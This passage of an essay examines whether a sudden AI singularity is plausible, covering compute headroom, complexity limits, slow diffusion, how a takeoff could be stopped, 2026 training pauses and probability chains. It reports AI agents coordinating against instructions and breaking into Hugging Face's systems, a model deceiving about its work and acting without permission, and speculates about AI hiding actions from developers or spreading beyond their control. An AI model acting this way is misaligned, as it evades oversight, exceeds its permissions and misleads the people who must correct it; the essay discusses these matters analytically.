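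Forethought estimates that chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude within today's technology, and by about six if they approach Landauer's limit. The number of chips could also grow by five orders of magnitude if AI's share of the world's electricity rose a hundredfold and solar power on Earth raised the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Capturing all the Sun's energy in space would add nine more orders of magnitude.

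*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) combines these estimates with the delays in each loop and the chance that the loop by itself could make progress accelerate. These chances don't account for human obstacles such as regulation.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Room for growth | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 12 orders of magnitude | 50% |
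| Chip technology | Many months to produce new chips | 6 | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 5 on Earth, 9 more in space | 80% |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth and 32 using all the Sun's output. Astronomers know the Sun's output precisely, but the software figure is mostly guesswork. For example, if the first AI that could do all AI research needed only 10^27 operations to train, the gap between it and human learning would shrink from five orders of magnitude to three.

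A factor of 10^23 may also amount to fewer big improvements than it sounds. In recent years, each thousandfold increase in effective compute has brought an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimate that if this continued, better software could produce about four more such jumps, better chip technology two, and greater chip production two to five. Together, these eight to eleven jumps could still produce something far beyond human ability.

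### How fast the hardware can grow

About half or more of this headroom depends on new hardware, which nobody can build in days. Epoch AI tracks how quickly the hardware is improving and spreading. The last column extends each trend to a thousandfold increase.

| Trend | Recent pace | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of leading chips | 40% a year | 21 years, if silicon's limit allowed it |
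| Computing power per dollar of chips bought | 49% a year | 17 years |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | Doubles every 10 months | 8 years |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | Doubles every 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | Doubles every 7 months | 6 years |

These rates are extraordinary for heavy industry, and some parts of the supply chain have grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Even if it kept doubling every quarter, a thousandfold rise would take two and a half years.

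The computing used for training may already be growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, while the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the largest training runs would take up a share of new chips that doubles every year. If a run used 1 percent of the supply today, the largest runs would need all of it in less than seven years.

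Data centres take one to several years to build. Colossus 2 went from no working chips in February 2025 to the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s about 16 months later. In November 2026 the largest site was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic. It had about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI expects the largest site completed by 2028 to be Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts, just over twice as much as New Carlisle.

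Electricity is a separate constraint. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the largest proposed sites, at several gigawatts each, plan to build and run their own off-grid power supplies. This avoids the wait for a grid connection but means building a power station as well as a data center.

AI could shorten these delays. *The industrial explosion* suggests that AI could first direct human workers well enough to make them at least as productive as today's best workers, and that robots could later replace them. Directing workers better requires no new machines, but it depends on how quickly people and regulations adapt, and there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Replacing workers requires building the robots.

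Davidson and his colleagues also argue that once robots build everything, effective compute might conceivably double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as today. Their evidence on chip production is that fruit flies, which have small brains, can double their numbers in days. This shows that physics permits rapid copying of something that computes, but flies find their materials ready-made in rotting fruit, and their brains cannot run arbitrary programs. Even at one doubling a day, software would take 40 days to improve by its full 12 orders of magnitude.

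They consider a near-term takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days "very unlikely" because computing power is limited and training takes months. A sudden singularity would have to come almost entirely from software improvements on existing chips, using only the computing power already available for experiments, even though they consider chip production the feedback loop most likely to accelerate.

### Whether hard problems cancel out the gains

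Critics have also argued that more computing power buys little, however much of it AI obtains. They rely on *computational complexity theory*, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a computer becomes 1,000 times faster. How much larger a problem it can solve in the same time depends on that growth:

| Work needed for a problem of size n | Largest problem after a 1,000-fold speedup |
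|---|---|
| Proportional to n | 1,000 times as large |
| Proportional to n² | 32 times as large |
| Proportional to n³ | 10 times as large |
| Proportional to 2^n | Larger by 10 |

If the work doubles with each added item, a thousandfold speedup lets a program that could handle 100 items handle 110, and another thousandfold speedup raises this only to 120. Many practical problems seem to be of this kind. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible trips, and no known method solves every large case quickly.

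Naam uses this reasoning in the essay with the square law for designing minds. He points out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, yet chemists still cannot simulate most molecules exactly. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold similarly argued that some mathematical problems will always be hard or impossible for computers, so people who work on them need never worry about losing their jobs.

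The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, lists the unstated assumptions behind such arguments. They assume that most of the tasks that matter are hard in this technical sense, so that even the best AI can solve only slightly larger problems than people can. They also assume that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards, and that those rewards do not add up to much over time. Gwern considers each of these assumptions doubtful or false.

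Complexity results usually describe how hard it is to find an exact answer in the worst case. Real problems are often easier, and a nearly perfect answer is often good enough. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. People can also change the problem, for example by marking a warehouse floor so that a robot that sees poorly can follow the markings. Myhrvold's own examples of machine success weaken his case, because computers beat everyone at chess and Go even though both games are hard in the way he describes.

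Complexity theory also ignores constant factors. Two machines may both need time proportional to 2^n while one runs each step a million times faster. The limits apply to human brains too, so they do not by themselves favour people over machines. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots wouldn't need perfect solutions to hard problems to defeat humanity, only better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave people.

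Small advantages can also add up. On 2016 ratings, the chess program Komodo would score about 94 percent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If there were no draws, it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Gwern finds a similar pattern in animals. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats and may not be 113 times as intelligent by any sensible measure, yet humans, unlike cats, have remade the planet. Each extra neuron may have added less intelligence than the one before, but the combined effect was still large.

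Gwern's reply refutes the claim that complexity keeps AI close to the human level, but it gives less support to the idea of a sudden rise. An advantage that grows over many games or decisions takes time to build up, and humans took many thousands of years to use their larger brains to gain control of the planet. Diminishing returns may also slow AI's improvement, even if they do not stop it. We cannot use complexity theory to determine by how much, because nobody knows which kind of growth in the table, if any, describes designing a better AI.

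Physics makes some computations impractical even for a superintelligence. A 256-bit encryption key has about 1.2 × 10^77 possible values. If a conventional computer at room temperature erased just one bit for each key it tried, trying them all would use the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10^22 years. But an attacker can get around encryption without searching for the key. Gwern lists methods the US National Security Agency has used, including planting hardware in computers during delivery, exploiting software bugs and stealing keys.

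### No infinity, but plenty of room

Physics rules out a mathematical singularity in computing power. *Computational capacity of the universe* applies Lloyd's reasoning to the whole universe and concludes that it can have performed no more than about 10^120 operations since it began. A computer that performed one operation on its first day and doubled its total every day would pass that number in 13 months. Any curve that goes to infinity, and any exponential, must therefore stop describing real machines at some point.

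The same bounds leave room for AI far above the human level. If Colossus 2 were as efficient as a brain, its 946 megawatts could run about 47 million human-level minds, or 47,000 that think a thousand times as fast as people. Physics does not guarantee that any of those minds could be more intelligent than a person, rather than just faster, but neither Landauer's limit nor Lloyd's sets a maximum at the human level. A thousandfold gain takes only three of the 12 orders of magnitude that Forethought allows for software, so that estimate could be a billion times too high and still leave enough room.

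## Whether the effects would be immediate and impossible to stop

An AI could far surpass human intelligence inside a data centre while life outside went on much as before. A sudden singularity also requires that the AI transform the world almost at once and that nobody be able to stop the process. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) lists imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation as separate claims.

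### Why the world may change more slowly than AI does

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that large economic and social effects will arrive "on the timescale of decades", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. They distinguish between invention, innovation (turning an invention into a useful product) and diffusion (the social process by which many people adopt it). In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, the next version of a language model is an invention, and a better legal research tool that uses it is an innovation. Diffusion is persuading law firms to adopt the tool, which developing the model sooner does little to speed up.

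In a presentation hosted by the World Bank, Narayanan compares this with the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else where it was. The big gains came decades later, after they rearranged their buildings and work around many small motors.

According to the same presentation, 40 percent of US adults use generative AI, but people use it in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. This use raises labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that AI makes the hours in which people use it about 25 percent more productive, so the overall effect is small mainly because people use it for so little of the working week. However, the figures date from 2024, before AI agents could do much work alone.

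More recent evidence gives the argument some support. In a mid-2026 essay in the newsletter Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith argued that machines more intelligent than people had already arrived, yet people still commuted, sat at computers and collected their pay much as before. Productivity growth was decent but not amazing, and employment had not been majorly disrupted. This is evidence against the view that superhuman performance in mathematics would transform the economy immediately. It is weaker evidence about an AI that could do whole jobs, because people still do the parts of their jobs that today's systems cannot.

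AI can also spread quickly. It took over most of the coding at Anthropic in less than a year and a half, because the work was digital and the staff knew the technology well. An intelligence explosion would require AI to spread through only a few such companies, so slow adoption elsewhere, such as at law firms, would not prevent one.

Narayanan replies that slow adoption also slows innovation. He argues that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades because developers had to put them on real roads to discover what they got wrong, and could expand only as fast as was safe. An AI that never left the data centre could learn skills like mathematics from practice problems that a computer can check, but it would stay poor at skills like driving however quickly it improved at AI research. People who disagree about the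 speed of transformation often disagree about which kind of skill is more common.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think some tasks leave little room for improvement. In a passage Smith quotes, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, because chance plays too large a part. Smith adds that in a chaotic system, a tiny measurement error grows into a huge forecasting error. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements 1,000 times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. A superintelligence would therefore still have to try many of its plans in the world and wait for the results.

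### One vaccine, stage by stage

Chan and colleagues accept that even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulation all take time. For example, Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took only two days to design, but the remaining stages took 11 months, even though the whole project was one of the fastest in the history of medicine.

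| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | What faster thinking could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine from the virus's genome | 11 to 13 January | 2 | Nearly all of it |
| Making and testing the first doses, and getting permission for a trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 | Planning and paperwork, but not production |
| Testing safety and dosage on small groups | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Analysis, but not the wait to see how people react |
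| Testing on 30,000 volunteers | 27 July to 30 November | 126 | Recruitment and analysis, but not the wait for infections |
| Review by the US regulator | 30 November to 18 December | 18 | Most of it |

If the design and the review had taken no time, the project would have lasted 322 days instead of 342. Even if the project had also skipped the early trials and made every decision instantly, producing the first batch took 25 days, volunteers had their two injections 28 days apart, and researchers counted infections only from 14 days after the second. The first infection that counted as evidence would have come no sooner than 67 days after the design, and a single infection could not have shown whether the vaccine worked. After the approval, companies had to manufacture billions of doses and health workers had to inject them one by one. A year later, roughly half the world's population had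 received a full course of any COVID-19 vaccine.

Besides speeding up the paperwork, AI could make better predictions, which would reduce the number of drugs that fail in trials. A good enough simulation of the human body might replace some trials, but researchers would have to check it against real patients before regulators had good reason to trust it. The pandemic also made this trial unusually quick, because so many volunteers caught the disease. Researchers testing whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease have to follow patients long enough to see them decline.

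These delays offer only limited protection against harm. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses copy themselves and spread on their own, while people have to manufacture and deliver vaccines. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital, so they may keep pace with each other. Where defence is slower than attack, the most dangerous effects of a fast takeoff could arrive well before the benefits, and long before the economy as a whole changed noticeably.

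### The case for a fast transformation

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If AI supplies vastly more research labour, discoveries that would have come decades apart arrive close together, along with the decisions they force on people. They list decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, and the moral status of digital beings. They argue that people cannot leave all of these decisions to future AI systems, because some will come too early.

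Faster technological change would give governments less time to respond to the problems it causes. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed on a treaty to limit them in 1987. If a century of change happened in a decade, those 13 years would shrink to about 16 months, but diplomats would still need time to meet, argue and get approval at home.

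AI could also change workplaces faster than electricity did because, unlike an electric motor, a capable AI could plan the reorganisation, retrain the staff and answer their questions. If AI replaced whole teams, new companies might be built around it, with no need to reorganise old ones.

A subtler obstacle, according to Smith's essay, is that much industrial knowledge exists only in the habits of the people who do the work. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. No single employee knows how Zeiss makes them this smooth, because each knows a different set of small tricks. An AI that had read every document in the world would still lack this knowledge, so it could not simply design a chip industry and order its construction.

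But Smith thinks AI could help companies acquire such knowledge by recording what workers do and suggesting many small improvements to test. He imagines companies optimising their production five times faster than today. This would be an economic revolution, though a gradual one. Chinese companies spent four decades learning to refine rare earth metals cheaply, so a newcomer learning five times faster would still need eight years.

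The fastest version of the argument involves an *industrial explosion*, in which robots build factories that make more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that this could follow an intelligence explosion. Suppose robots can do a thousandth of the world's physical work. If their number doubles every year, they will be able to do all of it after ten years, and if it doubles every month, after ten months. To reach that point in two weeks, their number would have to double every 34 hours.

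No heavy industry has ever grown nearly that fast. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, a sixteenfold increase, or one doubling a year. It had a world war to motivate it and existing car factories to convert. Robots that needed no sleep or training could probably expand production much faster, but the first of them would have to come from factories that people built. An industrial explosion might transform the world within a few years of AGI, which would be extremely fast by historical standards but much slower than a sudden singularity.

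### Whether the explosion is the right thing to argue about

In his November 2026 essay on the intelligence explosion, Smith writes that he is increasingly sceptical that discussions of AI safety should focus on speed. Almost every such discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion.

His earlier essay gives some grounds for this doubt. He argues there that AI could transform the economy without ever being much more intelligent than a person, because companies can make as many copies as they have chips for and computers can find patterns in more data than a person could hold in mind. If so, people could wait for an explosion that never came and be unprepared for changes of similar size.

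Smith is right that AI could have enormous effects without an explosion, and the vaccine example suggests that even an explosion would not make all of them immediate. Speed still matters because it determines whether governments have time to pass laws, and companies have time to fix their software, before a dangerous ability does harm.

### What stopping a takeoff would involve

People who call the rise of AI unstoppable may mean that nobody could stop it or that nobody would. The difference matters because people who choose not to stop it could change their minds, and Chalmers included a decision to stop among his defeaters. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, reject the idea that AI itself determines its future. They think institutions will continue to shape what happens.

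At present, stopping would be fairly simple physically. Only a few companies train the most capable models, in data centers that use as much electricity as a city, and the chips come from a small number of suppliers. An operator could shut down a site's computers in minutes. It would be harder for someone with that authority to notice the danger, decide to act, and prevent others from carrying on.

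Suppose a government needs three months to go from a warning to a shutdown order. It would have time to act in a takeoff that lasts ten months, but not in one that lasts two weeks, unless officials and operators had agreed in advance on what would trigger a shutdown. If their plan took two days to carry out, they could interrupt even the two-week takeoff, provided someone recognised it early enough.

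Chan and colleagues propose preparations that include procedures for pausing particular AI research workloads in data centres, and independent inspectors inside AI companies, similar to those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) describes a strategy from the research organisation RAND with similar measures, such as knowing who has how much computing power, technology for checking compliance with agreements, and "break-glass" plans for a crisis.

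An AI that had spread to computers outside its developer's control would be harder to stop. But building a successor takes much more computing power than keeping copies running on scattered machines. A hidden network of copies would have difficulty matching even the 25,000 or so chips that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. Shutting down the largest data centres could therefore slow or end the AI's improvement even if some copies remained.

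This advantage would shrink as the explosion went on. If training became a thousand times more efficient, the same training would need only about 25 chips, and closing a few large buildings would no longer be enough to stop it. Whether people can stop a takeoff may therefore depend on when they try, and the early months would be by far the best time.

### Competition, secrecy and loss of oversight

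Competition makes companies reluctant to stop. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by stopping for six weeks. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but agreement could be difficult.

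Careful companies may add to this pressure. Amodei hopes that a leading company with high standards will push others to adopt them, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to superintelligence to set an example also leads others to race. Both effects are plausible, and the second does not depend on the company's intentions.

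According to a passage Clark quotes from the RAND strategy, deterrence becomes possible if technology controls can restrain a rival country's AI programme. If they cannot, a country can continue dangerous development while others hold back. Chan and colleagues add that the prospect of a decisive military lead could tempt a rival to strike first.

Secrecy makes a takeoff harder to notice. Developers use their newest systems internally before they sell them, so AI could take over most of a company's research without anyone outside knowing. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting rules either do not properly cover this internal use or do not specify what companies must measure.

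The people inside might not know enough either. Chan and colleagues warn that as AI does more of the research, staff could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems. In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated with one another during a cybersecurity test, though they were supposed to work in isolation, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most had caused no known real-world harm.

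The Hugging Face incident shows that a developer can lose control of its agents for a time, but not that a developer could never regain control. The agents were also far from superintelligent. A much more capable system might hide its actions so well that its developer wouldn't notice them and so wouldn't try to stop it.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies stopped or delayed some of their work in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. The pause did not prevent the release of finished models, and OpenAI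 had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was more deceptive about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

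Cancelling the release was a real commercial sacrifice, since OpenAI had planned it for October. But OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer, and it expected them to be even more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra was public by November. Cancelling a release also has little effect on recursive self-improvement, which depends on how a company uses its models internally.

Anthropic's measures applied more directly to training and internal use. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay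 and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using such a public statement as cover, someone inside the company would probably reveal it.

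Even a genuine delay of this kind may achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. The effect is small partly because other research continues in the meantime, and a training run that starts later can use its discoveries. Anthropic would still gain the six weeks to improve its security.

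Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. The AI Futures Project estimates that doing this throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Under generous assumptions, the AI Futures Project expects the longer wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

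These estimates are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they may understate how much a wait would matter in the most sudden scenarios. A waiting period sets a minimum length for each round of improvement. Adding 14 days makes little difference to a round that takes three months, but it makes a one-day round 15 times as long, so ten rounds take at least 20 weeks. With a 60-day wait, ten rounds take at least 20 months. A company that obeyed such a rule for every new model could not complete a long series of improvements in a few days, although it could still get a large jump from a single round.

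The rule would have to cover small updates as well as major models, and every developer that could lead a takeoff would have to follow it. So far, Anthropic's 14-day wait is voluntary and applies only to Anthropic. The events of 2026 show that companies can interrupt their own work while people still direct it, even when rivals are close behind. No one has yet tried to halt all the leading developers at once, or to stop an AI that resisted and was more capable than its overseers.

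Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from it. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risks very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down only at home would not be enough. Amodei also supports coordinating with China on safety, and notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents.

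## How likely all the conditions are together

A sudden singularity needs all six conditions, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. Many sceptics assign each condition a modest probability, multiply these together and get a result close to zero. This method is valid only if each probability after the first is estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions are met.

### The chain rule

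The probability that two things both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

where P(B|A) is a *conditional probability*, the probability of B given that A has happened. With more events, each new factor is conditional on everything before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

This is the *chain rule*, and it always holds. Two events are *independent* if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. P(B|A) then equals P(B), and the rule reduces to multiplying the separate probabilities, as with coin tosses.

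Multiplying the probabilities of events that are not independent can give a badly wrong answer for the chance that they all happen. Suppose all the sweets in a jar are the same colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance that the first sweet is blue is 1/3. The chance that the first six are all blue is also 1/3, because if one sweet is blue, they all are. Multiplying six 1/3s together would give 1/729.

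For the singularity, the chain rule likewise uses the probability of very short rounds of improvement given the earlier conditions, rather than how likely such rounds seem today. Those conditions are that AI already does all the research and that each improvement already speeds up the next.

### Three steps and a wide range

Nielsen applied the chain rule to his three steps. Let A be human-level AI within 100 years, B its rapid and repeated self-improvement, and C the transformation of the world. If C cannot happen without B, nor B without A, then

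P(C) = P(C|B) P(B|A) P(A)

Nielsen gives each factor a range that a reasonable person might defend. He thinks nobody understood brains or AI well enough to justify a probability very close to 0 or 1. He also cites a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time.

| Factor | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
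| P(A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| P(B given A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| P(C given B) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.2% to just over 70% | About 1% to 50% |

Nielsen concludes that even a determined sceptic has to treat the Singularity as a serious possibility. But his definition of the Singularity covers more than a sudden one, since "rapidly" could mean years.

A reader objected in a comment on the post that the answer depends on how many steps one lists. For example, one could add that superintelligent machines must care about the physical world instead of retreating into virtual ones. Nielsen replied that an extra step changes nothing, because the product of the two new factors must equal the old P(C|B). The reader answered that anyone who followed Nielsen's method would give each new factor a range of about 0.2 to 0.9. Their product would then range from 0.04 to 0.81,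 instead of the original 0.2 to 0.9.

Nielsen is right about the mathematics, but the reader has found a weakness in the method. The probability ranges come mostly from general caution about extreme numbers, so they stay much the same however many steps the argument is divided into, and each added step lowers the combined probability.

Another reader doubted that C needs B, since enough copies of an AI with only human-level intelligence could transform the world. If so, Nielsen's product is too low because it leaves out a way to reach C.

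### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) make the most thorough calculation of this kind in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote the paper for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10 to 45 percent. They define *transformative AGI* as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they take to be under $25 an hour. They list ten requirements and give each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are met.

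| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running the equivalent of one person costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Robots become cheap, good and plentiful | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, such as by advising caution | 90% |
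| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The probabilities of the five technical requirements multiply to about 1 percent, and those of the five requirements about avoiding delays and disasters multiply to 38 percent. The total is therefore low mainly because of the technical requirements, especially the one for running costs, at 16 percent. If that requirement were certain to be met, the total would be 2.5 percent.

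The 0.4 percent forecast is for transformative AGI, and it is not an upper limit on the chance of a singularity by 2043, because a singularity could happen without transformative AGI. A software intelligence explosion needs no robots or new factories, and automated researchers could start one even if they cost far more than $25 an hour. Transformative AGI could also arrive and spread gradually, without an explosion.

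Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they checked for two common mistakes. To avoid overlooking other routes, they kept the requirements general enough to cover many kinds of AI. To make the probabilities properly conditional, they imagined a world already on its way to AGI. In that world they expect companies to build chip factories much faster than today, but also higher risks of regulation, war and engineered pandemics.

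Critics replied that the list still demands too much. One compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average. If each is equally likely to fall on either side, that method gives 1/32. The right answer for bell-shaped distributions is 1/2, because high values can offset low ones. Similarly, very efficient software could make up for mediocre chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders denied making this mistake, and their 16 percent probability for the running-cost condition does combine estimates for software and hardware.

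The 46 percent for producing enough chips is harder to defend, because it also depends on how much computing power AGI needs. They consider manufacturing easy if AGI needs around 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needs a billion. If AGI costs less than $25 an hour to run, it probably needs relatively little computing power, so the chance of making enough chips should be well above 50 percent.

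Some of the estimates are also out of date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows progress by much. Even if that is far too optimistic, the 60 percent estimate for inventing the algorithms by 2043 now looks low. The 40 percent estimate for fast learning is easier to defend, since today's models still learn poorly from experience.

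The estimate for running costs is probably the most outdated. It assumes that a brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times Forethought's figure. If each of the 1,200 or so OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident had used that much, together they would have needed more than 100 times the computing power of Colossus 2. Those agents were not AGI, and the estimate allowed for an error of four orders of magnitude in either direction. But AI can evidently do a lot of skilled work with far less computing power than the middle of that range.

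Other requirements look no more likely to be met than before. Cheap, capable robots are still uncertain, and deliberate delay may have become more likely. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

If we raise each of the first three probabilities in the table to 90 percent and leave the other seven alone, the total becomes 7.6 percent, 19 times the original figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it would take unreasonably high probabilities to get above 10 percent, but three years of progress have made some of those probabilities reasonable.

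### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this way of reaching low numbers the *multiple-stage fallacy*, which means making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and giving each too low a probability. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave each a 50 percent chance, which makes about 2 percent overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four of them. By Silver's figures, the chance of getting through the other two was 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

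Yudkowsky thinks the main mistake is failing to condition the probability of each stage on success in the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than the forecaster believed, and should do better in the fifth. This is hard to allow for in advance, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one. People also forget that there may be several ways to reach the same result.

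The remaining problem is that people avoid extreme probabilities, so caution about each stage can make them too confident that the whole event will not happen. Someone who never goes above 80 percent for any stage can't give a ten-stage event more than 11 percent. If an event is 90 percent likely and is split into 24 equally likely stages, each stage needs a conditional probability of 99.6 percent. A forecaster who gave each stage 95 percent, thinking that was confident enough, would get 29 percent for the whole event.

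Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work by dividing the question into many stages. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other ways it could work because he considered them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. Later in the discussion, someone recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, had used it all the time.

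Other defenders of the method point out that the chain rule is true. Forecasters go wrong when they treat optional stages as required or give numbers that are not really conditional, and a careful forecaster can avoid both errors. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of an AI takeover this way, with an explicit conditional probability for each premise, so critics can say exactly which premise they reject.

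Yudkowsky has identified real errors, but his advice never to reason in this way goes too far. Trump's success is one case, and events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. A single overall guess also has biases, which are harder to find because the guess comes without reasons. Forecasters can guard against such errors by estimating the same event with three stages and again with ten. If the answers differ widely, at least one set of probabilities is wrong.

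### How much dependence can matter

Suppose that each of the six conditions for a sudden singularity has a probability of 0.3. If they are independent, the probability of all six is

0.3^6 ≈ 0.0007

or about 1 in 1,400.

Now suppose that they have a common cause. There is a 0.3 chance that we live in a favourable world, where AI research is easy to automate and speed up, and each condition has a probability of 0.9. In the unfavourable world, each has a probability of about 0.043. The overall probability of each condition is the same as before:

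0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.043 ≈ 0.3

Within each world the conditions are independent, so the probability of all six is

0.3 × 0.9^6 + 0.7 × 0.043^6 ≈ 0.16

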